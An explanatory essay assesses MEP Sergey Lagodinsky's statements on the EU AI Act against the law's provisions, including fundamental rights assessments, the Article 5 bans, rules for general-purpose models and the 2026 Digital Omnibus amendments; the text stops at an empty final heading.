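# Sergey Lagodinsky's assessment of the final EU AI Act and the March 2024 plenary vote

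## Lagodinsky's role in the AI Act and his overall verdict

Sergey Lagodinsky is a German Green Member of the European Parliament (MEP) who helped negotiate the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. On 12 March 2024, the day before Parliament approved the law, he told the chamber that it was weaker than Parliament had wanted but much better than no regulation at all. In a press statement the next day he was warmer, calling the Act a "quantum leap". The speech and statement total only about 400 words, but he names particular provisions, so readers can check his verdict against the law.

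The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI according to the harm each use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first legal framework on AI. It bans a short list of uses, such as social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or personal traits. High-risk systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing or migration, are legal only if they meet certain conditions. Some other uses are subject to transparency rules. For example, anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it as artificial. Most AI falls into none of these categories. Thierry Breton, then the commissioner responsible for the Act, told MEPs that low-risk uses were by far the most numerous and would face no barriers, according to the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024).

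Separate rules cover general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies can build into many products. These rules apply to the model itself, whatever its eventual use. Breton described simple transparency measures for every such model and stricter requirements for powerful models that could have systemic effects across the EU's internal market. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Lawmakers have since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems and received final approval from the Council, the body of member state governments, in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

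### How the Greens divided the work

In the European Parliament, one member, the rapporteur, leads on each bill. The other political groups each appoint a shadow rapporteur, who follows the bill, negotiates changes with the rapporteur and the other shadows, and reports back to the group. A shadow can influence the bill but cannot veto it. A provision needs a majority to enter Parliament's position, and must then survive the trilogue, the closed negotiation with the Council and the Commission.

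The committees for civil liberties (LIBE) and for the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) led jointly on the AI Act, so the bill had two rapporteurs, the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache. Greens/EFA, the parliamentary group of Greens, regionalists and, at that time, Pirates, had a shadow rapporteur in each committee, Lagodinsky in LIBE and the Dutch MEP Kim van Sparrentak in IMCO. *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a short profile from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the German Greens, describes the two as negotiating the Act together for the group. By June 2023, before the hardest part of the work had begun, van Sparrentak counted a year and a half and hundreds of hours at the negotiating table.

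Lagodinsky was judging a text he had helped write. He knew what Parliament had asked for and what it had given up, but he also had a reason to present the result as a success for his group. He has continued to work on the Act since then. The Parliament's author profile *Sergey Lagodinsky* lists him as the legal affairs committee's representative in the working group on the Act's implementation and enforcement.

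### From the proposal to the vote

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law on 21 April 2021. The Council set out its position in December 2022 and Parliament followed in June 2023, according to Radel-Cormann (2024), *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*. Parliament voted 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, on 14 June. Before the vote, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) proposed amendments to let police use biometric features to identify people in real time in exceptional cases, such as a search for a missing person or a terrorist threat. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* records that Parliament rejected all of those amendments and confirmed a ban on remote biometric identification.

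Lagodinsky spoke in German in the debate on the eve of that vote. He told the EPP that the groups had made a good compromise and should respect it, not work against it. The European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023) contains the full speech. Its themes were honesty, reliability and trust. He said that consumers had to be able to trust AI, that companies needed reliable guidelines, and that lawmakers had to be honest enough to draw a line where AI endangered fundamental rights, discriminated against people or damaged the environment. He mocked software that supposedly detects whether Manfred Weber, the EPP's leader, is happy or cross, or reads the sexual orientation of everyone in the room from their faces. He used his sharpest language to reject mass surveillance with AI, reminding members that they were neither the Chinese People's Congress nor the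 Russian Duma. He added that most AI applications would rightly fall outside the rules. He recommended *Technologierealismus*, or technology realism, as a position between pessimism and optimism about technology, and said without reservation that the balance in the package was right.

His written statement after the vote was equally confident. It appeared in the Greens/EFA release *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), which opened by announcing a full ban on biometric mass surveillance in Europe's public spaces. Lagodinsky credited the group with adding several obligations to the text, including a fundamental rights impact assessment, a written analysis of whose rights a high-risk system may affect. He also said the bans would cover biometric mass surveillance, predictive policing, and AI said to recognise emotions, gender or sexual orientation.

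The trilogue ended in December 2023 after a final session that Breton said lasted 38 hours. Parliament kept the rights assessment and won rules for GPAI models, but made concessions on police use of biometric identification. Parliament's press release on the deal, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, describes "narrow exceptions" under which police may identify people biometrically in public places, live or from recordings, with a judge's prior approval. In the release, Benifei and Tudorache both presented the outcome as a success and emphasized rights, enforcement and the most powerful models.

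Until the member states' ambassadors backed the text on 2 February 2024, some observers feared that Germany, France and Italy might still block it, according to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Parliament's two lead committees approved it on 13 February by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The full Parliament approved it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). The compromise won more votes than Parliament's own, stricter position had nine months earlier, but more members also voted against it, and abstentions fell by almost half.

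Lagodinsky's tone changed over those nine months. In June 2023 he defended Parliament's text against people who wanted to loosen it, and said its balance was right. By March 2024 the trilogue had loosened it, and he told the chamber that the law was weaker than Parliament had wished. His press statements changed too. In 2023 he listed predictive policing and emotion recognition among the practices that the law would prohibit, without limits on either ban. In 2024 he was careful to describe a narrower law, in which the ban on emotion recognition concerned "students and employees" and only "certain instances" of predictive policing were covered. His reasons for wanting a law had hardly changed. Both statements recalled the group's long support for a "human-centric approach", and the technology realism of his 2023 statement reappeared in 2024 as a wish for innovation that is "dynamic, yet controllable".

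### What he said in March 2024

Van Sparrentak spoke for the Greens/EFA group in the debate of 12 March. The European Parliament's record marks her speech as "on behalf of the Verts/ALE Group", using the group's French abbreviation. Lagodinsky spoke later, in English and in his own name. The difference matters because the group's members disagreed about the law. Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the Greens, used his own speaking time that afternoon to oppose it.

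Lagodinsky began by arguing that innovation is always an opportunity, but only for those who can steer it to benefit the economy, society and humanity before it makes them obsolete. He therefore called the Act a "timely attempt to control the future developments before they control us". This was a reply to the complaint, common in the same debate, that rules hold innovation back. For Lagodinsky, control makes innovation worth having. A critic could accept all of this and still vote against the Act, because the case for acting early does not show that this particular law steers innovation well.

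He then turned to the text and conceded its main fault, that it was "weaker than the regulation that we, as this Parliament, have wished". He did not say who had weakened it, but Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who spoke for her group in the debate, said that Parliament had been unable to overcome the member states' opposition to a ban on live biometric surveillance.

Lagodinsky judged the law "better, much better" than having no rules, which he likened to "an AI Wild West", and credited it with breaking new ground on many points. He then listed the losses, followed by the gains. The press statement of 13 March, in a Greens/EFA release, overlaps with this list but is not identical to it.

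| | Speech, 12 March 2024 | Press statement, 13 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | An end to indiscriminate mass surveillance; bans such as the one on emotion recognition aimed at students and employees; fundamental rights assessments; environmental obligations; regulation of "foundational models" | Bans on emotion surveillance of students and employees and on certain instances of predictive policing or categorisation of citizens; rights impact assessments for certain deployers (the organisations that use AI systems); environmental obligations; high-risk status for AI in migration |
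| Gaps | No complete ban on biometric facial recognition; no comprehensive ban on the observation of behaviour by AI | Protections against facial recognition that "could have been more robust" |

The speech is franker than the press statement, which omits the gap on behavioural observation and the plain admission that the law fell short of Parliament's wishes. The statement also gives more credit to the group's own work ("Thanks to our efforts"). But it is more exact in one respect. It identifies the deployers and kinds of policing only vaguely, but its repeated use of "certain" indicates that limits exist. The speech claims without any such qualification that indiscriminate mass surveillance is no longer possible.

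Van Sparrentak's statement directly follows Lagodinsky's in the press release, so the two are easy to confuse. Van Sparrentak wrote that systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini would have to undergo full testing before entering the EU, and that their developers would have to be more open about training methods, data and energy use. She also referred to the Dutch child benefits scandal and complained about an unprecedented Big Tech lobby. Lagodinsky's statement does not mention general-purpose models, and his only comment on them in these two texts is a brief reference to "foundational models" in the speech.

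Their regrets also differed. Van Sparrentak told the chamber she would have liked stronger bans without loopholes, binding environmental standards, and mandatory testing for all large language models and image generators, where the Act requires it only for the largest. Lagodinsky's two regrets both concerned surveillance, a natural concern for a civil liberties committee. He counted the environmental obligations as a gain, without further comment.

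Across the speech and the statement, Lagodinsky compared the Act with Parliament's June 2023 position, which it failed to match; with the Commission's 2021 proposal, which he said the group had managed "to substantially improve"; and with having no law at all. The comparison with the proposal is a better guide to what Parliament achieved than the comparison with no law, because some kind of AI law was likely once the Commission had proposed one and the governments had agreed on their version. Hahn also compared the Act with the proposal and similarly concluded that Parliament had improved it, though she would have liked stronger protection of civil rights and more enthusiasm for innovation.

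The comparison with no law at all is relevant to a different question, whether to accept the deal on the table. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of The Left, thought the alternative to the Act was a better act later, not no law. She told the chamber it would be better to be second than to signal to the world that snooping on citizens is acceptable. Waiting was a gamble, because European elections were three months away and a new Parliament would have had to take up the file with many of the same governments that had just refused a full ban. Lagodinsky's preference for the deal looks like the sounder judgement of the odds, at least for someone who thought the rest of the law worth having.

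His image of a Wild West is less convincing, because it exaggerates the gap in EU law. In March 2024 the EU already had its data protection law, the GDPR, and Breton reminded members in the same debate that they had recently adopted laws on digital services, digital markets and data. Companies that built or used AI had to obey these laws whether or not the AI Act passed. The EU still lacked general rules written for AI systems and models.

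## The protections he counted as gains

Among the gains Lagodinsky listed, the bans already apply, but the rights assessments and the migration rules do not. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them six days before they were due to start.

### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Lagodinsky told the chamber, "We introduced fundamental rights assessment." The Commission's proposal did not require such an assessment, which dismayed civil society groups, according to Gill-Pedro, a legal scholar at Lund University. Parliament added the requirement by amendment, and it became one of the most contentious parts of the negotiations.

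Article 27 of the Act specifies who the "certain AI deployers" in Lagodinsky's press statement are. It applies only to systems in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, an assessment is required when these systems are used by public bodies or by private organisations that provide public services, which would include many private schools and hospitals. Other companies must make one only if they use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure, such as power grids, are exempt regardless of who uses them.

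A city's benefits office might buy a system that scores claimants by how likely they are to be ineligible, so that caseworkers know whose files to check first. Annex III lists decisions on public benefits as a high-risk use. A provider can sometimes argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a minor task, but not if the system profiles people, as this one does. The office must therefore write an assessment with six items before it first uses the system. The right-hand column is an invented illustration.

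| Article 27 requires | The benefits office might write |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer will use the system | Scores put open files in order; a caseworker decides whether to stop a payment |
| The period and frequency of use | Every week, for a three-year contract |
| The categories of people likely to be affected | All claimants, especially single parents and people with irregular incomes |
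| The specific risks of harm to them, given what the provider has disclosed | Families lose income while the office investigates a false alarm; errors fall more often on some groups |
| The human oversight | Which staff can overrule a score, and how the office trains them |
| The measures to take if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints | Back payments, a complaints desk, a named manager who can switch the system off |

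The office then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. In similar cases, the office can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, but it must update the assessment when circumstances change. As a public authority, it must also enter a summary in the EU's public database of high-risk systems.

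Nobody has to approve the assessment, and Article 27 does not oblige the office to drop a system whose risks it cannot reduce. Parliament's June 2023 text would have required deployers to refrain from using a system if they had no plan for mitigating the harm, and to involve representatives of the people affected as far as possible. The final law mentions such involvement only in a recital, a non-binding explanatory passage, under which deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", in the wording reproduced by Springlex, an unofficial site. Article 99 sets maximum fines for deployers who breach their general duties under Article 26 but does not mention Article 27, so the penalty for skipping an assessment depends on national law. Each member state also decides whether and how far its regulator can fine public authorities.

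If a private logistics company buys software to rank job applicants, the software is high-risk because hiring is on the Annex III list. A biased ranking can shut people out of work, much as a biased score can deprive them of benefits. But the company doesn't have to do a rights assessment, because it provides no public service and hiring is neither credit nor insurance. If the city bought the same software to recruit clerks, it would have to do one.

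Under Article 26, the company must still follow the provider's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. The GDPR will often also require a data protection impact assessment, a similar analysis focused on personal data. But no rule in the AI Act requires the company, or most other private employers, to identify in advance which groups their software might harm and what they would do about it. Parliament's 2023 text would have bound nearly every deployer of an Annex III system, so the word "certain" in Lagodinsky's statement reflects a considerable retreat from that position.

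Gill-Pedro is more hopeful and concludes that the assessments give member states a critical means of protecting fundamental rights. That is plausible for welfare offices and other public bodies, provided regulators read what deployers send them. The worst known cases arose in such bodies, including the Dutch child benefits scandal that van Sparrentak mentioned.

### Emotion recognition, predictive policing and categorisation

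Article 5 of the Act contains its outright bans. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Two days later, the European Commission published its interpretation of them, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which does not bind the courts.

Lagodinsky's phrase "students and employees" is close to the Act's text on emotion recognition, which bans AI that infers a person's emotions in "workplace and education institutions". Systems with a medical or safety purpose are exempt, according to a table of the bans by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). The Commission reads "workplace" broadly enough to include recruitment and probation periods, according to HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. But it limits the ban to systems that use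 biometric data, such as facial expressions or voice patterns, so the ban does not cover software that guesses an employee's mood from the wording of emails.

The ban on emotion recognition also does not cover people outside work and education. A company may not analyse the voices of its call-centre staff for signs of irritation, but it may analyse customers' voices, subject to the rules for high-risk systems. Police may use the technology on suspects, and border guards may use it on travellers. Parliament's 2023 text would have banned these uses as well. According to the European Parliament's record of the March 2024 debate, Breyer warned that officials could still use unscientific face-reading algorithms to accuse truthful people of lying. He was right that the Act does not forbid this.

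The press statement claimed a ban on predictive policing AI "used in certain instances". Article 5 forbids the use of AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime if the assessment rests "solely" on profiling or on personality traits. The law firm Freshfields and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* both use that word to describe the ban. A police force may not use AI to rate a man as a likely burglar based only on his age, address and family circumstances. If the system also weighs other relevant evidence, the ban no longer applies and the system is classed as high-risk instead.

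The article also makes an express exception for police use of AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts" directly linked to criminal activity, as Taylor Wessing quotes the text. The ban generally doesn't cover software that forecasts where burglaries will happen either, because it concerns predictions about individual people. "Certain instances" is therefore accurate, and if anything overstates the ban's scope. Parliament's 2023 version did not contain the word "solely", and it also covered administrative offences and predictions about groups.

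Van Sparrentak was less careful, promising the chamber that nobody would ever again be classed as a criminal or fraudster "purely based on a calculation". Article 5 gives some support to the promise about criminals but less to the one about fraudsters, because its ban concerns criminal offences. A benefits office that scores claimants for errors and overpayments is subject to the high-risk rules and the assessment described above, neither of which prevents it from using the score.

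The phrase "certain instances" also applies to the last ban in Lagodinsky's sentence, on the "categorization of citizens". Article 5 prohibits systems that use people's biometric data, such as their faces, to deduce their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired image collections, or categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The list of traits is also closed. Lagodinsky had named gender and sexual orientation in June 2023, but only sexual orientation is on the list. Age and disability are also missing.

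The Omnibus left all three bans unchanged and added two more, on AI that generates intimate images of real people without their consent and on AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

### Environmental obligations

The Act supports Lagodinsky's claim about "environmental obligations" less than any of his others, because most of its environmental provisions are voluntary for companies.

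A few duties are binding. Developers of GPAI models must document their models' energy consumption, or an estimate of it, and give the figure to regulators on request. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, which the Act defines to include serious harm to the environment. Neither duty limits energy use or requires a company to reduce it.

The remaining provisions work indirectly. Article 40 obliges the Commission to ask Europe's standards bodies for documents on how to reduce the energy and other resources that high-risk systems use, and on the energy-efficient development of GPAI models. Companies do not have to follow these standards. Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct that may include commitments on environmental sustainability, an idea already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Article 112 requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on the progress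 of the energy standards and to consider whether binding measures are necessary.

Van Sparrentak's wish for "binding environmental standards", in the same debate, therefore gives a more accurate picture of the text. The two Greens do not strictly contradict each other, since a duty to disclose energy use is an environmental obligation of a kind, but Lagodinsky's speech alone suggests that the Act requires more. In 2023, Parliament had wanted every high-risk system to be able to log its energy consumption and resource use throughout its life, but negotiators dropped that requirement in the trilogue.

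The Omnibus repealed none of these provisions. Its recitals cite the late preparation of standards for high-risk systems as a main reason for the postponement.

### Migration

Lagodinsky said that AI for migration purposes "is deemed high-risk and is therefore subject to certain obligations". This is correct for the uses listed in Annex III, which include lie detectors and similar tools, and systems that assess whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk, help officials examine asylum and visa applications, or identify people at borders. Software that forecasts migration flows is not on the list, although Parliament had wanted it there. The Commission's original proposal already treated migration as a high-risk area, so this was less of an achievement for Parliament than the rights assessment.

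Before selling a high-risk tool for use at borders, a provider must set up a risk management process, check the training data for quality and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. The tool must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. For most migration systems, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside inspector. The border authority must then follow the provider's instructions, supervise the tool and, as a public body, assess how its use affects fundamental rights.

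Migration authorities register their AI systems in a section of the EU database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. These entries do not include the summary of the rights assessment that a benefits office has to file for its systems.

Critics wanted bans because they thought no conditions could make some of these uses acceptable. Cornelia Ernst of The Left told the chamber that the lack of bans on AI in migration and border control was as bad as the long list of exceptions for live facial recognition. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in *AI Omnibus deal* (2026) that the law still permits abusive emotion recognition against "people on the move". Jean-Lin Lacapelle, on the far right, was glad that Parliament had defeated what he called the left's scandalous proposal to ban the prediction of illegal border crossings. Tudorache, the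 co-rapporteur, spoke of "additional prohibitions" in a list that included migration and border management, but Article 5 contains no ban specific to either.

The general bans apply at borders, so an officer may not use software to infer a traveller's religion from a photograph, but they do not cover the tools that most worry critics. The restriction on predicting crimes does not normally apply to a system that predicts whether someone will overstay a visa, and the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and education does not cover a lie detector used on an asylum seeker. Lagodinsky's wording was accurate, but it did not mention the protections that his allies in civil society had sought and failed to get.

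### The Digital Omnibus and the new timetable

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act before its high-risk rules had started. Niestadt (2026) explained in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for Parliament, that many member states had not yet designated their regulators and that the technical standards companies needed were late. The Greens opposed the idea from the start. In *Digital Omnibus* (Greens/EFA, 2025), a press release issued the day before the proposal, they called for an independent enforcement agency instead of "a blank cheque for Big Tech". Lagodinsky also signed a letter from Reintke, Eickhout and colleagues, written for the group, warning the Commission that reopening key digital laws could harm European sovereignty and democracy.

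Parliament nevertheless adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026 (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and it entered into force on 27 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). It delays the rules for Annex III systems, such as those for hiring, benefits and migration, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delays the rules for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The rights assessments in Article 27 of the AI Act apply only to Annex III systems, so they will begin in December 2027.

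The Omnibus also changed the wording of two paragraphs of Article 27, both reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A deployer that has already made a data protection impact assessment may now refer to its relevant sections, or copy them in, instead of repeating the analysis. The AI Office's template must allow for this where relevant. The amendment does not change which deployers must make an Article 27 assessment, the six items it must cover or the requirement to notify the regulator. It saves paperwork and should do little harm so long as regulators notice when a deployer has copied an analysis of data protection and left out discrimination.

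The delay has a larger effect because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. A recital to the Omnibus confirms that one early sale exempts every later unit of the same model. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so the benefits office would eventually have to comply, but the logistics company might never have to. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of hiring software in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), saying that such a system "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely".

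Lagodinsky told Soares in April 2026, while the negotiations were still under way, that this provision was "a loophole" and "a weak spot". He warned that the delay would encourage companies to release their riskiest systems early, since those carry the most obligations. The incentive is real, although buyers may hesitate over a product that its maker cannot significantly redesign without losing the exemption. But the exemption was already in the Act he had praised in March 2024, with a cut-off date of 2 August 2026, and neither his speech nor his press statement mentioned it. The Omnibus gave companies sixteen more months to use it.

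He also objected to proposals to regulate AI in products through separate laws for each sector, calling them "very dangerous" because existing product laws lack safeguards written for AI. Lawmakers partly went ahead, moving machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and telling the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028. EDRi fears those requirements will deal with physical safety and neglect how AI in machines can monitor workers or set their pace. The new law does call for a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so the outcome depends on what the Commission drafts.

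EDRi urged Parliament to reject the whole deal as deregulation "presented as simplification", but acknowledged as a success that lawmakers had kept a registration requirement the Commission wanted to drop. It applies to providers who decide for themselves that a system on the high-risk list is not high-risk. Lawmakers did reduce the information that these providers must enter. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticised the Omnibus for the opposite reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Her description fits Article 27 well, since its substance survived, but fits the timetable less well, because a hiring system that reaches the market before December 2027 can stay exempt from the high-risk rules for as long as its design stays essentially the same.

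## Rules for general-purpose models and Europe's place in the world

Lagodinsky counted "the regulation of foundational models" as a gain, and it was one compared with the Commission's proposal, which came nineteen months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT and contained no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its success surprised EU lawmakers, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy still wanted codes of conduct for such models instead of binding duties, but the binding duties survived. According to the European Parliament's record of the March 2024 debate, Breton called them an initiative of Parliament and thanked the rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs for it, so Lagodinsky could have claimed more credit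 here than he did.

### What developers of models must do

Articles 51 to 55 put basic duties on nearly every company that offers a GPAI model in the EU, and further duties on those whose models carry systemic risk. Under the Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause. The Commission's AI Office enforces both sets.

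| Duty | Models | Who gets to see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model's design, training, testing and energy use | Nearly all | The AI Office and national regulators, on request |
| Explain the model's abilities and limits | Nearly all | Companies that build products on the model |
| Keep a policy for obeying EU copyright law | All | The AI Office, on request |
| Summarise the content used for training | All | The public |
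| Evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour | Systemic risk | The AI Office, on request |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | Systemic risk | The AI Office, on request |
| Report serious incidents | Systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators, without undue delay |
| Protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft | Systemic risk | The AI Office, on request |

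The documentation duties do not apply to free and open-source models whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), unless the model carries systemic risk. The copyright policy must explain how the developer finds and respects notices from rights holders who do not want their work used for data mining. The public summary must be broad enough to help those rights holders but need not list every work.

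Much of this is paperwork, but other companies depend on it. A firm that builds hiring software on someone else's model cannot meet its own duties for high-risk systems without knowing where the model tends to fail.

Kai Zenner, a parliamentary adviser who worked on the Act, wrote in 2024 that the duties for systemic risk would apply to only "a limited number" of providers, such as OpenAI. These companies test their models themselves or hire someone to do it. Unlike a medicine, a model does not need an authority's approval before its release. Van Sparrentak's promise of full testing before models enter the EU is therefore easy to misread as a promise of official approval.

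Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which experts drew up with industry, civil society and academics. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused. The code adds detail where the Act is general. For example, signatories commit to assigning four responsibilities for systemic risk within the company: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment and adds a detailed checklist. It came out in October 2026, when companies had already worked with the code for more than a year.

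### Chatbots and synthetic content

Under Article 50, anyone who offers a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. Deepfakes must be labelled, though the duty is lighter for art and satire. AI-generated text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, though the Omnibus gave companies with generators already on the market a little longer to start marking their output.

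Lagodinsky did not name transparency as a gain in either text, though other negotiators did. Breton made the labelling of synthetic content one of his four main points, and Benifei told members that devices would recognise deepfakes through invisible watermarks. Benifei promised too much, because the Act requires the mark but does not require phones or browsers to detect it.

### The compute threshold

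Under Article 51 of the Act, regulators presume that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten million billion billion) floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single calculation on a chip, such as an addition or multiplication.

A rule of thumb gives the number for a language model: multiply six by the number of parameters (another word for the weights) and by the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs

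6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is 20% over the line. If the developer stopped at 8 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply, although the two models would probably behave much alike.

The Act allows exceptions to this threshold in both directions. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing it, or of learning that it will, but may argue that its model is exceptionally harmless. The Commission can also designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as its test results or its reach. A model is presumed to have a large market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can change the threshold without reopening the whole law.

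Models below the threshold are exempt from the mandatory testing that van Sparrentak had wanted to extend to them. Breton defended the two levels as a way to manage systemic risks without overburdening developers. He has a good case for dangers that depend on exceptional ability, such as help with building a biological weapon, since a test would rarely find much in a small model. But compute is only a stand-in for ability, and better training methods produce equally able models with fewer operations.

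The threshold is least suited to image generators, and Van Sparrentak's objection is strongest for them. They usually need far less compute than the largest language models, and even a small one can make fake nude pictures of a classmate. The Omnibus has since banned that particular abuse, regardless of the model's size.

### His complaint about energy data

Lagodinsky said little about general-purpose AI models in 2024, but he has since pursued one of the rules that apply to them, the duty in Annex XI of the Act to document energy use. The code of practice excuses developers from this in some cases where they lack the data. In July 2025 Lagodinsky called this a loophole that broke the law and asked the Commission to close it when assessing the code (Bertuzzi 2025: *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'*).

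The Commission answered that it could only judge whether the code as a whole was adequate and could not amend it. Lagodinsky then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (2025). The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. She asked the Commission to address the energy question and to explain why it thought it had no power to assess individual parts of the code. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, the complainant, identified only as a Member of Parliament, also wanted the Commission to approve the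 code by a formal act so that the code would apply uniformly across the EU.

The text of the Act supports Lagodinsky's position. Under Annex XI, a developer that does not know how much energy its model used may estimate it from the computing resources used. This is simple for the model in the example above. Suppose that each chip completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws one kilowatt, cooling included. Training then takes 3 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 8.3 million chip-hours, and uses about 8.3 gigawatt-hours of electricity. The real figure could differ a good deal, but the Act requires only an estimate.

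The Commission could correctly reply that a voluntary code cannot cancel a legal duty, so developers must still provide the figure even if the code exempts them. But companies that follow the code expect the AI Office to treat them as compliant, so an exemption in the code is likely to become standard practice.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 8 October 2026 and encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026). The Ombudsman cannot order the Commission to act, so the Commission will decide whether to do so. The Commission has commissioned a study on how to measure the energy AI uses in training and operation, which may lead to an energy and emissions label, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*.

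### Regulation first, then investment

Lagodinsky said in his speech that without rules there would be an "AI Wild West", that with them Europe had shown it "feels the pulse of history", and that the next task was investment in AI "made in Europe". The phrase "Wild West" exaggerates the gap in EU law as a whole, but it is fairly accurate for GPAI models. Before the Act, no EU law required developers to test a model for dangerous abilities or to report a serious incident with one. Other governments had mostly relied on voluntary promises, and Breton said enforcement set the Act apart from them.

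Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who spoke for the legal affairs committee, took a less favourable view of Europe's position. He told the chamber that the law would be right for a leading AI nation, "but we are not one", and warned the EU against becoming the world's *Knöllchen-Behörde* (parking-ticket office). Tudorache, by contrast, called on the EU to use its diplomatic weight to export its rules. Lagodinsky's speech fell between these positions. He took pride in the rules, but the only next step he named was investment, which Voss could also have supported.

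In 2024 he did not specify an amount or a method. Earlier in the same debate, Breton had described a programme to build "AI factories" around European supercomputers, which would offer start-ups computing power, data and expertise. He said three European supercomputers were among the world's ten most powerful and two more were on the way.

By December 2025 Lagodinsky was proposing an alternative to the Commission's plan for "gigafactories", much larger computing centres that it wants to add to its nineteen AI factories. At a panel in Brussels, which PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Innovation Gambit* summarises, he questioned the business case for gigafactories and suggested putting the money into a sovereign wealth fund, through which the EU would buy shares in European companies that were already thriving or had strong growth potential. He also described AI as a competition between models of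 society as well as between business models, and argued that Europe could make security, freedom and democratic values a selling point.

Ray Pinto of DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, replied that trustworthy AI already existed, because no company could survive by selling biased products. This is too optimistic, because the customer for hiring software is the employer, and a rejected applicant may never learn that the software was biased. But Pinto's remark exposes a difficulty for Lagodinsky. If buyers do not notice the difference between trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, they will not pay extra for the European kind, and its makers will need the law or public money to compete.

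At the same panel, Lagodinsky asked Gaspard Demur of the AI Office why the Commission had taken the energy provisions out of the code. Demur answered by describing plans for a law on cloud computing that would link permits for data centres to their energy efficiency.

### Reach beyond Europe

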